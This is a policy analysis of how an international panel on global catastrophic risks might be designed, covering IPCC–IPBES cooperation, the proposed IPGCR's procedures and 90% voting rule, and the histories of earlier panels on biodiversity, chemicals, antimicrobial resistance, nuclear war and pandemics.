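### What keeps the two bodies apart

The IPCC and IPBES assessment schedules do not match. IPBES plans to bring its second global assessment to its plenary in the second half of 2028. The IPCC volume closest to this subject, on impacts and adaptation, could appear between July 2028 and April 2029 under the four timetables that Bomzan lists. IPBES will therefore have to write most of its assessment before the IPCC volume is finished. The planned workshop could help, because experts can exchange findings in person years before the governments in both panels approve them.

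The two bodies also have different members. IPBES had 153 member states in February 2026, compared with the IPCC's 195, so at least 42 governments that can vote on an IPCC summary have no vote in IPBES. The United States has announced that it intends to leave IPBES. Governments that belong to both bodies would have two chances to object to a sentence in a joint summary, while the others would have one.

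A full joint report would also be hard to approve, because if IPBES changed a paragraph that the IPCC had already approved, the IPCC would have to discuss it again. The 2020 workshop avoided this problem, but some governments now want tighter control over workshops.

The dispute peaked at the IPCC's meeting in Bangkok in March 2026. One of the working groups had attached the proceedings of the Paris workshop on tipping points to its progress report. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), Saudi Arabia, with India's support, asked for their removal, arguing that the organisers had bypassed the panel and that attaching the proceedings would require line-by-line approval. Skea replied that expert meetings do not need the panel's approval and that deleting the proceedings would reduce transparency. Belgium and France also opposed deletion. The panel moved on without formally taking note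 of the progress report.

At the same meeting, Saudi Arabia proposed requiring the panel or its bureau to approve workshop invitations. It also wanted workshops to reflect the consensus of experts. Governments made no decision on these proposals and left the review of IPCC procedures to future sessions. Under such rules, a workshop like the one in 2020 would still be possible, but it would take longer to arrange, and a few governments might be able to block it. During a discussion of IPBES, Saudi Arabia also said that engagement between the two bodies must be separate from the IPCC's approved projects and not interfere with them.

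Joint work also faces a more scientific difficulty, because the two bodies treat indigenous knowledge differently. IPBES adopted a framework that takes account of different knowledge systems at its second plenary, in 2013, and it has experts who specialise in indigenous and local knowledge. The IPCC relies mainly on published research, though it says it organised a workshop in early 2026 to consider which knowledge systems it could engage with. For example, a community may have observed for generations how a grassland recovers after fire, without anyone publishing its observations. IPBES has procedures for working with such a community, but the IPCC would find its knowledge harder to use. To write a joint report, the two bodies would first have to agree on what counts as evidence.

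This obstacle looks easier to remove than the others. New Zealand and Australia told the IPCC that cooperation with IPBES could help both bodies learn about indigenous and local knowledge, and IPBES has planned a webinar on methods and would invite IPCC representatives. Few governments seem to object to scientists comparing methods unless the comparison might produce conclusions that the governments have not approved.

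### Separate institutions, shared scientists

Bridgewater and Kim wrote in 2025 that the workshop had suggested change might be coming, but that "each silo remains resolutely separate". This is a fair description of the institutions. The IPCC and IPBES have no common calendar or joint work programme, and they have taken years to arrange even a second workshop.

The IPCC's chair is an observer on the expert panel that oversees IPBES's scientific work, and attended two of its meetings online in 2025. The secretariats exchange information, and so do experts who work on scenarios and assessments. These contacts cost little and probably explain why the two bodies rarely contradict each other on subjects such as energy crops.

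Many ecologists study climate change as a normal part of their work, so the steering committee for the joint IPCC and IPBES workshop could easily find 50 people who understood both climate change and biodiversity. A coordinating layer for catastrophic risk could not count on such overlap, because very few people have worked on both asteroid impacts and grain markets, or on both radiation and pandemics. The organisers of a similar workshop would first have to help the participants understand each other, and four days might not be enough.

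### Who would choose the subjects?

Workshops between pairs of bodies also become impractical as the number of bodies grows. Eight bodies form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2). If a coordinating layer held two workshops a year, it would need 14 years to cover each pair once, and each body would take part in seven workshops. The eight bodies also form 56 groups of three, which these workshops would not cover.

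Many pairs of bodies are not worth a joint workshop. Asteroid trackers and biodiversity experts, for example, have little to discuss until someone specifies an impact. Even useful pairs could miss the main problem. One workshop might study how a nuclear war would damage the ozone layer, and another how the resulting cold would affect crops, but neither would estimate how much food would be left when both happened together. It would be better to start with the question of how much food would be left and invite experts from every body that could help answer it. The 2020 workshop had 50 participants, enough to include people from five or six fields.

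Someone would have to choose the question, and IPBES's experience suggests that a large plenary does this slowly. In February 2026, IPBES members discussed adding one more report by 2030. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they suggested subjects including the links between biodiversity and pollution, poverty, cities or climate change. They asked their bureau and expert panel to prepare a proposal for the next plenary, in the second half of 2027, so choosing the subject will take about a year and a half or more.

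A new panel might not produce reports faster than an existing body. While IPBES was meeting, governments were holding the first session of a separate panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. IISD's *IPBES launches business and biodiversity assessment* quotes an analysis suggesting that IPBES might produce a report on pollution before the new panel, because the latter still lacked basic institutional arrangements.

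A small steering committee could choose much more quickly, as the 2020 workshop's committee did when it picked its experts. It might select one question every year or two and publish each report without plenary approval. Governments could ignore such reports, but the Bangkok dispute shows that some delegations already object to workshop findings that the IPCC does not endorse. Those delegations would probably demand more control if the reports began to influence policy.

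## What would a standalone panel look like?

A new panel would not have to fit its work around existing plenaries, but it would need its own rules for choosing subjects, authors and wording. In *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, Bressler and Alstott (2023) propose the most detailed rules so far. Their panel would review published research, as the IPCC does, but would also recommend policies, which the IPCC avoids. The IPGCR is only a proposal, and Bressler said in an online discussion of the idea that he knew of nobody working to set it up.

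The IPGCR would cover only risks that could cause human extinction or a worldwide collapse of civilisation. The usual threshold is lower, at the death of 10% of the world's population. Bressler and Alstott estimate that the Black Death killed about 13%, but they leave it out because civilisation did not collapse everywhere. To assess a pandemic that might kill 800 million people, the panel would first have to argue that it could bring down civilisation.

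### How the IPGCR would work

The UN General Assembly would create the panel by resolution. Bressler and Alstott think this is achievable because most of the General Assembly's resolutions pass without a vote, including the one that endorsed the IPCC in 1988. Each participating country would appoint one delegate, who would represent it on both political and technical matters. The delegates would hold a large meeting every five years and a shorter one every year, and would vote remotely in between. They would elect an Executive Board of a chair and three vice-chairs from different disciplines, and a board of five for each working group. At least two of the five would come from developed economies and at least two from developing ones.

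The delegates would decide how many working groups to have, but Bressler and Alstott use two as an illustration. One would report on specific risks, and its eight possible subjects include nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI, super-eruptions and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The other would have a job that no existing body has, which is to study questions that matter for many risks, such as how to forecast rare events, how failures spread from one system to another, and how to make infrastructure more resilient.

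Each report would go through five steps.

1. A working group's board proposes a subject. Delegates have one month to vote yes or no, and the proposal needs 90% of the votes cast.
2. The board picks two team leads, one from a developed and one from a developing economy. For a report on a specific risk, one must be a natural scientist or technical expert and the other a social scientist. They recruit volunteer authors, who draft the findings in about a year and meet in person two to four times.
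3. A review monitor, who does not belong to the working group, sends the draft to outside experts. The authors must respond to every comment, and the panel publishes the comments without names.
4. The authors write a second draft, and the team leads add a technical summary and a summary for policymakers. Experts review the new material. Delegates have two months to comment, and they also vote on each policy recommendation so that the authors can see how much support it has.
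5. The authors make their final changes, and the delegates vote again. They vote once on the findings as a whole, on each section of the technical summary, and on each line of the summary for policymakers. Everything needs 90% to pass.

A report would take between 18 months and two years, including several months for the first review. This is ambitious but possible, since the UN's review of existing ocean assessments took its experts two years. Most of the steps resemble the IPCC's, and the panel would save time mainly by choosing smaller subjects and voting remotely instead of waiting for the next plenary. Bressler and Alstott contrast their panel with the IPCC's large reports, which appear every five to eight years. This exaggerates the difference, because the IPCC also publishes special reports on narrower subjects.

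Every five years, each working group would also summarise its reports. Its board would start drafting in the third year, and delegates would discuss the text at their fourth annual meeting. In the first cycle, the delegates would have to elect the boards and agree on procedures before work on any report could start. The first summary might therefore cover only a few reports, though Bressler and Alstott expect it to be among the panel's most widely read documents.

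The unusually open review process would suit most subjects but be dangerous for a few. A report on engineered pathogens or attacks on power grids could help an attacker even if it drew only on published papers, because the authors would have collected and checked the facts. By the fourth step, the draft would have reached outside reviewers and up to 193 governments, so nobody could expect it to stay secret. Bressler and Alstott do not propose a procedure for withholding dangerous details. A panel could reduce the danger by focusing on consequences. To estimate how hospitals and food supplies would cope with an engineered pandemic, the authors would need to know roughly how fast the disease spreads and how many people it kills, but not how to make the pathogen.

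### What the 90% rule would change

The IPCC has no such voting threshold. Its chair, Jim Skea, told governments in March 2026 that they use their "best endeavours to achieve consensus", according to an IPCC press release (2026). Bressler and Alstott chose a 90% threshold so that their panel could act without everyone's agreement.

If every UN member voted, a line of the summary would need 174 of 193 votes to pass, so it would take 20 objectors to block it. Missing votes do not count when delegates choose a subject. If the same applies to the summary's wording, fewer objectors can block a line when fewer governments vote.

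| Governments voting yes or no | Votes needed | Objectors who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 193 | 174 | 20 |
| 119 | 108 | 12 |
| 100 | 90 | 11 |
| 50 | 45 | 6 |

Low turnout is likely because a small country's delegate would have to judge reports on nuclear weapons, volcanoes and forecasting methods line by line, often with little help. The row with 119 votes is based on the UN General Assembly's approval of the UN AI Panel in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with two abstentions, as reported in Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). That result would pass a rule requiring 90% of votes cast but fail one requiring 90% of all UN members, since 117 is only 61% of the membership. The founders of a panel would need to write "votes cast" into every part of the rule, not just the part about choosing subjects.

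A 90% vote might not have settled the IPCC's dispute over its timetable. The four governments that have argued most loudly for later publication could not have blocked a decision by themselves. But Carbon Brief describes a split between two broad groups of countries, and if each group had at least 20 members, each could have vetoed the other's timetable. The IPGCR would still avoid this dispute, because its working groups would finish their reports at different times and would not need delegates to agree on a common schedule.

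The rule fits the panel's other main aim less well. Bressler and Alstott want the experts to report where they agree, where they disagree and how uncertain they are, rather than seek consensus. They also want reports to include "long tail" possibilities outside the range most experts consider probable. Authors could do all this in the findings, which delegates accept or reject as a whole. But policymakers mostly read the summary, where delegates could remove individual lines.

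Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of a disaster this century at 1 in 10, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and the summary gives each estimate its own line. Twenty governments that disliked the first estimate could delete it, and readers would then assume the experts had agreed on the lower one. Authors could prevent this by putting both estimates in one sentence, but the same 20 governments could then delete the whole sentence.

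A report on nuclear war would test the rule hardest. The nine nuclear-armed states could block a line if fewer than 90 governments voted, but not if all of them did. NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence, has more than 30 members, enough to block a line even if every government voted. Any group that large would have a veto if its members voted together.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop about estimating AI risks, describes the same weakness in the IPCC. The participants liked that the IPCC could combine independent risk models into one assessment, but noted that its consensus rule had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates. They doubted that technical measures alone could protect an assessment body from such pressure, because broad participation also gives the body its legitimacy. Bressler also believes that needing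 195 governments to sign off makes the IPCC more cautious than the United States' National Climate Assessment, and he expects that the IPGCR might be more cautious than a national panel too. He still sees value in this, since cautious findings would show which policies most governments could accept.

That is a reasonable defence of the vote on policy recommendations, but not of the vote on scientific findings, because the probability of an eruption does not depend on what governments can accept. The panel could come closer to its aims with a simple change: printing the number of delegates who support each line of the final summary, instead of deleting lines that lack enough support. Delegates already record this number for each recommendation at the fourth step. Governments could then register an objection without hiding the finding from everyone else.

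### What would it cost?

Bressler and Alstott expected their panel to need only a small budget. For comparison, they put the IPCC's budget at roughly $4.5 million a year, citing a 2016 document. According to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*, the IPCC's budget for 2027 is $11.7 million, 2.6 times as much. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the IPCC was early in an assessment cycle in 2016, whereas in 2027 its authors will be in the middle of writing three large volumes. Spending also differs from the budget. The IPCC's trust fund spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025, according to an IPCC (2026) paper on fundraising, and most of the fund's money pays for people from developing countries and economies in transition to attend meetings.

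Even $11.7 million comes to only $60,000 for each of the IPCC's 195 members. The budget is small largely because the authors are unpaid. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reports that researchers volunteer hundreds of hours each. The IPGCR would also depend on volunteers. Bressler and Alstott list 16 possible subjects. As a rough estimate, if the panel wrote one report on each over five years, and assuming 20 authors per report giving 300 hours each, the authors would work 96,000 hours. That equals about 11 full-time jobs for the five years, not counting the reviewers, board members and delegates. At $100 an hour, the authors' work would be worth almost $2 million a year.

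Each working group would also have 5 to 10 paid staff. The developed countries with members on its board would pay for them, so a board election could change which countries pay. A government might also hesitate to nominate a candidate if winning a seat meant having to pay for staff.

Volunteers may be harder to find than money. The 16 reports would need 320 authors on these assumptions, and few researchers specialise in catastrophic risk. Bressler and Alstott argue that people in ordinary disciplines do most of the relevant research, without thinking of it as research on catastrophes. This is convincing for the first working group, which could recruit volcanologists, epidemiologists and arms control experts. The second group would have more trouble, because few people outside the small specialist field study how failures spread across the whole of civilisation. Bressler and Alstott name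 three research centres in that field as examples, one of which, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

Relying on specialists in catastrophic risk could also bring in their assumptions. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that one school of thought dominates the study of existential risk. It defines the risk by how much future value humanity might lose, and draws on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist ethics, which Cremer and Kemp say most people do not share. The IPGCR's mandate refers only to extinction and collapse, so it avoids this definition. But its second working group might also write about ethics and how to weigh costs and benefits across time, and the choice of authors could decide that report's conclusions.

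### Would it repeat the work of the IPCC and WHO?

The IPGCR would overlap with other bodies. The IPCC already covers climate change, and WHO has several sources of advice on pandemics, for which other researchers have proposed a separate intergovernmental panel. Bressler and Alstott reply that their panel would have a sharper focus. In a report on climate change, it would assess whether warming could cause civilisation to collapse, and how it might make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. The report would draw on some of the same experts and literature as the IPCC, but most of the IPCC's subjects, such as the cost of solar power, would be irrelevant.

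The UN's Global Risk Report would overlap less with a standalone panel. The Secretary-General committed to publishing a second edition by December 2026 to track how perceptions of risk are changing, according to IISD. A panel that reviews research could check whether those perceptions match the evidence.

People who agree that the IPCC neglects the worst outcomes still disagree about who should assess them. Kemp, Xu and colleagues asked the IPCC itself for a special report on catastrophic climate change. More recently, Stott, Lo and colleagues called for a separate assessment in *We need a global assessment of avoidable climate change risks* (2026). They say the IPCC plays a crucial role but concentrates on what scientists know with most confidence. Their co-author David Obura chairs IPBES, so support for a new assessment comes partly from inside the existing system.

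According to Stott and colleagues, a risk assessor first asks what could do the most damage and then how likely it is, while someone making a prediction first asks what will probably happen and then how it would affect society. The risk assessor chooses a threshold, such as 5 metres of sea level rise, and estimates how the chance of crossing it changes over time. In their example for London, a rise of more than 10 metres by 2200 would triple the area vulnerable to severe coastal flooding. They acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate precise probabilities for outcomes like this, and they label their figures as illustrative.

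The same method could help with the objection that asteroids, pandemics and wars are too different for any cross-hazard panel to put on one scale. Bressler and Alstott propose giving every report on a specific risk the same structure, covering direct and indirect impacts and their scope, timing and likelihood, so that readers could compare the risks. But a shared structure would not make a calculated chance of an asteroid impact comparable with a judgement about nuclear war.

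With a threshold, the different experts would at least be answering the same question, such as what could cut the world's food production by a quarter for two years. Their answers would not add up to a single probability, but they would all describe the same loss, and a government could use them to decide how much food to store.

### Designs without a delegates' vote

Stott and colleagues suggest that the UN Secretary-General could appoint a climate risk advisory council, funded by the governments that support it. They say this could be flexible and fast. The International Science Council, the WMO or another international organisation could lead the assessment instead, with help from bodies such as WHO, the World Food Programme and IPBES. The first assessment would cover only the most severe risks, and the council could update it about every five years. Governments would not have to approve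 the text line by line, so they could not strike out the worst cases. But the Secretary-General could appoint cautious members, and governments that did not pay for the council could easily ignore it.

In *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, prepared for the Global Challenges Foundation, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2019) propose a permanent technical advisory body for all catastrophic risks. It would operate at arm's length from governments and publish independent reports, and it could have a sub-group for each risk. The IPCC and IPBES would continue, either under the new body or in cooperation with it. Two further offices would examine new technologies and represent the interests of future generations.

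A standalone panel would use methods from the insurance industry. An insurer can simulate thousands of possible storms, calculate the losses from each and estimate how often a very bad year would occur, even if none has happened yet. This works fairly well for eruptions and asteroid impacts, because physics and the geological record narrow the range of plausible events. It works less well for wars and engineered pathogens, because people choose whether and how to cause them and may change their plans in response to defences.

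Lopez-Claros and colleagues leave many practical questions open, including the body's size, its cost and how it would choose its members. Their wider plan would replace the Security Council, which would require a new or revised UN Charter. The General Assembly could create the advisory body without these changes, since it can already create subsidiary bodies. But the body's sponsors may care more about the larger reform. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026) argue for a conference to review the Charter, and agree with a new report from the Global Challenges Foundation that no single institution can deal with these risks alone.

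Others have proposed an office inside the UN. In The Millennium Project's *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021), academics, diplomats and futurists wrote an open letter urging UN Secretary-General António Guterres to support a study of whether the UN should have an Office on Strategic Threats. The office would collect information on dangers to human survival and coordinate research on them. The examples included AI beyond human control, nuclear escalation, a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field and an accident at a particle accelerator. The letter does not suggest who would decide how much attention each threat deserves. According to The Millennium Project's *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General*, the organisers delivered it in September 2021 and Guterres replied, but governments have not created the office.

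The three designs avoid the 90% rule's main weakness, which is that a minority of governments can delete a finding. They also give up the rule's intended benefit, which is evidence that most governments accept the result. The IPGCR could keep some of each advantage by publishing its findings without a vote and letting delegates vote only on the recommendations.

### Would a new panel politicise the subject?

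When Bressler and Alstott published their proposal online, a reader objected that an IPCC-like panel could make catastrophic risk as divisive as climate change. The reader argued that the IPCC grew influential when governments wanted to cooperate globally, and that even then it did little to change the course of climate action. With more rivalry between countries and more resentment of international institutions, a new panel of global experts might give populists a target. If reducing a risk requires broad public support for difficult measures, it might be safer for each country to present the measures as its own.

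Bressler replied that national and international assessments help each other, partly because the same scientists often work on both. He also denied that the IPCC had caused the polarisation over climate change. He thought opponents of climate action would have been just as hostile without it, and that the IPCC had made some basic facts hard to dispute, so even sceptics often accept them before arguing about costs. He added that IPBES, a newer panel with a similar structure, had not divided people.

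The critic answered that the concern was about what such a panel represents, not about anything the IPCC had done wrong. Hardly anyone in the United States treats biodiversity as a national political issue, so the lack of controversy over IPBES proves little. Bressler's example has since become weaker still, because the United States has announced that it intends to leave IPBES. The United States also voted against the UN AI Panel, joined only by Paraguay.

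These cases show that an international panel can lose the support of a powerful government, but not that it turns voters against the policies it assesses. To show that, researchers would need to compare public opinion on similar risks with and without a panel, which they cannot do for climate change. The critic's argument is strongest for subjects that are not yet partisan. Few voters have a position on volcanic winter, and a national agency could probably build a food reserve without mentioning the UN. But a country cannot prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic alone, so its government would have to persuade other governments at some point, with or without a panel.

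Politicisation can also come from inside a panel. In the IPCC's dispute over its timetable, Bomzan reports, supporters of a slower schedule warn against "politicising" climate science by timing the reports to suit the Paris Agreement's review. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state, by contrast, told Carbon Brief that it was a "travesty" for a few countries to keep delaying science that could save lives. The IPGCR would face such disputes more often than the IPCC does, because its delegates would vote on policy recommendations as well as on science. A government that feared a recommendation to reduce its nuclear arsenal would have a reason to attack the evidence behind it, or to vote against starting the report.

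## What have governments chosen before?

Since 2005, governments have debated whether biodiversity, chemicals, drug-resistant infections, nuclear war and pandemics each needed a new panel or better use of existing bodies. They agreed to create a panel on each subject except pandemics, although the panel on drug resistance had still not started work in November 2026.

### Biodiversity: seven years of talks

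IPBES grew out of a conference in Paris in January 2005, where French President Jacques Chirac backed a consultation on a new source of scientific advice about biodiversity. That year, more than 1,360 experts completed the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a review of the world's ecosystems that its sponsors had planned as a one-off.

The French consultation included regional meetings during 2007, and participants in almost every region reached a different view, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–12 November 2008* (2008). Those in North America could not agree that the world needed a new mechanism, while those in Africa generally thought it did. Europeans discussed a "network of networks", and participants in Asia wanted an intergovernmental panel to serve five biodiversity treaties. South Americans proposed both a new panel and a plan to strengthen existing networks.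 In November 2007 the steering committee ended the consultation without recommending a new institution. It asked governments and donors to keep considering the matter and asked UNEP to call a meeting.

UNEP held that meeting in Putrajaya, Malaysia, in November 2008, and several large countries were sceptical. China thought a new mechanism would be a burden and wanted to use existing ones better. The United States said there was no consensus and warned against haste. Brazil wanted a panel inside the main biodiversity treaty, under the treaty's own scientific advisory body. Many developed countries favoured an independent body that would synthesise research and issue early warnings, while some developing countries cared more about training and research capacity. The meeting's chairs recommended that UNEP study the gaps in the existing system.

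Delegates discussed the gap analysis in Nairobi in October 2009. UNEP's secretariat listed five needs, including regular assessments and scientific independence, and offered two or three possible responses to each. Some responses would give existing bodies more money or new mandates, and others relied on a new mechanism. Delegates could choose differently for each need. Guatemala and Ghana wanted to combine the two approaches to help governments use the findings. But most delegates wanted a new mechanism for assessments, and a majority also preferred one for securing scientific independence, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 October 2009* (2009).

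Even the chairs of the treaties' existing scientific bodies supported a new mechanism rather than coordination alone. Speaking for them, Grenada called the mechanism critical for spreading information, provided that it did not replace those bodies.

The decision came in Busan, South Korea, in June 2010, at a meeting of delegates from 85 countries. They had three options:

- create a new platform that would not duplicate existing bodies;
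- strengthen the existing bodies and create nothing new;
- create a platform and also improve coordination among the existing bodies.

The EU, Switzerland, Mexico, South Africa, Brazil and Iran favoured both strengthening the existing bodies and creating the platform. Bangladesh preferred the platform alone. Japan, South Korea and Norway could accept either option, and Japan said it could not see a clear difference between them. The United States, China and Colombia would not take a position until they knew what the platform would look like. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 June 2010* (2010) names no country that wanted only to strengthen the existing bodies. Delegates approved the platform on the last evening, over the objections of Cuba and Nicaragua.

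Brazil's position had shifted considerably in two years, probably because the proposal had changed. In Nairobi, Latin American governments had asked for capacity building to be one of the platform's two main functions, alongside assessment. Poorer countries might be less likely to support a catastrophic risk panel that offered them only reports.

The dispute in Busan over "emerging" issues would almost certainly return in a debate about catastrophic risk. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States wanted the platform to look at such issues. China, Brazil, Iran and Indonesia objected that deciding which issues are emerging is a political judgement, and delegates were still arguing about the word on the final day. The dispute was minor for biodiversity, but a catastrophic risk panel that could not examine emerging hazards would have to leave out much of AI and biotechnology.

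Governments founded IPBES in 2012, seven years after the Paris conference. It is a stand-alone body outside the UN, with secretariat support from UNEP, according to Carlson, Trisos and colleagues in *Pathways to an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics*. Coordination among the older bodies fared worse, and the group of treaty chairs last met that year. Many governments had said they wanted both the platform and coordination, but only the platform got its own plenary and budget. Anyone who proposes a hybrid for catastrophic risk should probably secure funding for coordination separately, before a new panel attracts all the attention.

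### Chemicals: a panel after coordination

Governments had coordinated the main chemicals treaties before they created a panel. The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions cover hazardous waste, trade in dangerous chemicals and long-lasting pollutants. Bridgewater and Kim say clustering the three was relatively easy and saved considerable effort. UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook* also covered some of the same science. Governments still wanted an assessment body, which suggests they did not see shared administration as a substitute for one.

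UNEP prepared a paper on the options, and in March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly called for an independent intergovernmental panel whose member governments would approve its work programme. A working group spent three years on the details. Governments established the panel in June 2025, and it held its first plenary in February 2026.

The chemicals negotiators took more than three years to get from the resolution to the founding of their panel, even though they could copy from both the IPCC and IPBES. IPBES itself was founded about two years after Busan. Governments seem to negotiate the rules of each new plenary almost from scratch, whatever models they have. Creating a standalone panel on catastrophic risk with a plenary could therefore take several years of talks about procedure, even if the General Assembly approved it quickly.

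The panel covers chemicals in the environment and their effects on ecosystems, so its remit also overlaps with that of IPBES. Bridgewater and Kim expect the panel to focus more than the older bodies on scanning for new problems and on links with companies.

### Drug resistance: a mandate but no panel yet

Antimicrobial resistance develops when microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. It directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in one year, according to a *Lancet* study cited in Fletcher (2026), *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting*. For more than a decade, researchers have called for a body like the IPCC on antimicrobial resistance.

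In 2019 a UN coordination group on antimicrobial resistance (AMR) recommended creating a group of global leaders, a partnership platform for governments and other organisations, and an independent panel on evidence. The first two exist, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Background and Rationale*. Governments waited until September 2024 to request the evidence panel, when they used a UN declaration to ask the four agencies behind the One Health panel to set up the new one in 2025.

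The agencies planned to launch the panel on 10 December 2025, according to South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025), but moved the launch to 2026. In November 2026 the panel was still due "later this year", according to Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026). By then the agencies had written its terms of reference, rules for choosing members, a policy on conflicts of interest and a process for setting its work programme. The budget cuts that Fletcher describes at the UN institutions leading on drug resistance probably contributed to the delay.

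Disagreement about the role of governments also complicated the design. An early draft gave the panel strong intergovernmental features. ESCMID, a European society of infectious disease specialists, objected in its *Contribution to the zero draft of the IPEA founding document* that the General Assembly knew about the IPCC and IPBES and had deliberately asked for an "independent" panel instead. The next draft gave the decisions to a committee of 30 experts. A policy brief from Global Strategy Lab (2025) and ESCMID described this structure as simpler, but said it involved governments less directly.

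Leaving out a plenary does not guarantee speed. The four agencies still had to agree among themselves and consult every UN member state, and they have missed their original deadline by about a year.

### Does a panel's structure matter?

Edwards and Goh studied existing health panels to help the founders of the drug resistance panel. They began with about 30 panels, commissions and similar bodies, narrowed the list to 17, and chose six for detailed study. The six deal with food security, natural resources, non-ionising radiation (such as radio waves), One Health, climate and health in Europe, and the response to COVID-19. Edwards and Goh compared their governance, independence, mandate, funding, use of knowledge, ability to adapt, and outputs. They concluded that the new panel's success may depend less on its internal structure than on its position among other organisations.

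Some of their cases support this. Critics accuse the commission on non-ionising radiation, a non-governmental body, of having ties to industry and using data selectively, yet more than 100 countries have adopted its exposure guidelines. The Independent Panel on COVID-19 was the most structurally independent of the six and had its own large secretariat, but Edwards and Goh saw a risk that nobody would take up its recommendations. The food security panel advises a UN committee that uses the panel's reports to develop policy, and Senegal has put some of the panel's recommendations into a national strategy. But a 2017 review found that few people outside the food and agriculture agencies in Rome knew of the panel.

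In each case the panel's influence depended on whether an organisation needed its work, as it does for the UN's radiation committee. But the comparison cannot show that structure is unimportant, because Edwards and Goh say the panels' structures varied little. Five of the six had the same three or four tiers. Such small differences cannot explain why some panels did better than others, but a very different design might still have changed the results. None of the six has an IPCC-style plenary that approves summaries line by line, and Edwards and Goh left the IPCC and IPBES out of the detailed comparison, so their finding is little evidence of whether a plenary would help or harm a catastrophic risk panel.

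They also report evidence that procedure matters. The food security panel became more inclusive around 2018, and critics say its consensus-based method makes it slow. It chooses its report topics up to five years ahead. Edwards and Goh suggest that the drug resistance panel should accept some requests from its governing body but also be free to start work on its own, which would suit a body that must respond to unexpected hazards.

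Edwards and Goh's most useful finding for catastrophic risk may be that too little contact with anyone outside the parent organisations is a greater danger than duplication. They base this on the experience of the panels on food security and natural resources. Governments raised the worry about duplication at all three biodiversity meetings, and it is the usual objection to any new panel. A standalone panel would have to build outside contact, while a coordinating layer would have it from the start, at least with the bodies it connected.

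### Nuclear war: a small panel with one job

The panel on the effects of nuclear war took much less time to create. In 2023 scientific advisers to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons recommended a new UN study. Their co-chair, Zia Mian, told Inter Press Service that they wanted it to examine whether the physical, environmental and social effects of a nuclear war could interact and cause cascading harm. The UN's last broad study of this kind was from 1988. Ireland and New Zealand sponsored a resolution, the UN's disarmament chief said in a speech (Nakamitsu 2026, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*), and the General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024.

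In the committee vote on 1 November, 144 countries supported the proposal and only France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed it. Of the other nuclear-armed states, China voted in favour, and the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). The three opponents could not stop the panel, although they could have blocked it under a consensus rule.

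The panel's mandate suggests why governments did not give the work to UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists the effects the experts must examine, including those on climate, public health, agriculture, ecosystems and the world economy, over periods from days to decades. UNSCEAR could assess the radiation, but it has no mandate to assess a collapse in harvests. There may also have been a political reason, since France, Russia and the United Kingdom all belong to UNSCEAR and their delegations could have influenced the study from inside.

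The General Assembly avoided a long negotiation over procedure by making the resolution the panel's terms of reference. The panel has 21 members and no plenary, and will write a single report. According to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, it has seven working groups, meets every three months and is due to finish by autumn 2027. Its chair, the physicist Ana María Cetto, reported on its progress to a General Assembly committee in October 2025 (Cetto, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, 2025). In April 2026, governments, scientists and international organisations took part in a consultation in New York, alongside a review conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Human Rights Now, *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*, 2026).

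A small panel can also damage its credibility more easily. Masao Tomonaga, a member who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters at the launch that the panel hoped to influence nuclear-armed states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". He stated this conclusion before the experts had done the work, and it goes further than the famine estimate that Stauffer and colleagues cite. Tomonaga does not speak for all 21 members, but the governments that voted against the panel or abstained can now quote him if they dislike the report.

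This panel covers only one hazard, but it is the closest governments have come to assessing a global catastrophe from the first event to the final deaths. Its mandate ends with its report. A coordinating layer could keep any estimates of lost harvests up to date and adapt them to volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, which would be a cheap and useful first task.

### Pandemics: a panel that dropped out of the treaty

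COVID-19 led to many calls for an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics. Carlson and colleagues list supporters including an expert panel commissioned by the G20 group of large economies, an IPBES workshop and several groups of researchers. The new body would assess pandemic risk over the long term and involve a large, globally representative group of scientists, as the IPCC does for climate change. WHO's existing advisory groups usually have 10 to 30 members and narrower tasks.

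During negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement, Bangladesh and the Africa Group suggested provisions for a panel on pandemic science and technology, but these did not reappear in public drafts after the sixth negotiating session. Early drafts would also have created a smaller panel of experts to advise the treaty's parties. Negotiators weakened that text over several sessions and then deleted it. Governments adopted the agreement in May 2025 with neither panel.

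In 2024, governments added to an existing arrangement by amending the International Health Regulations. The amendments created a committee where governments can share good practice, with a subcommittee for technical advice. This is roughly what strengthening existing bodies involves, and it is much less ambitious than a global scientific assessment.

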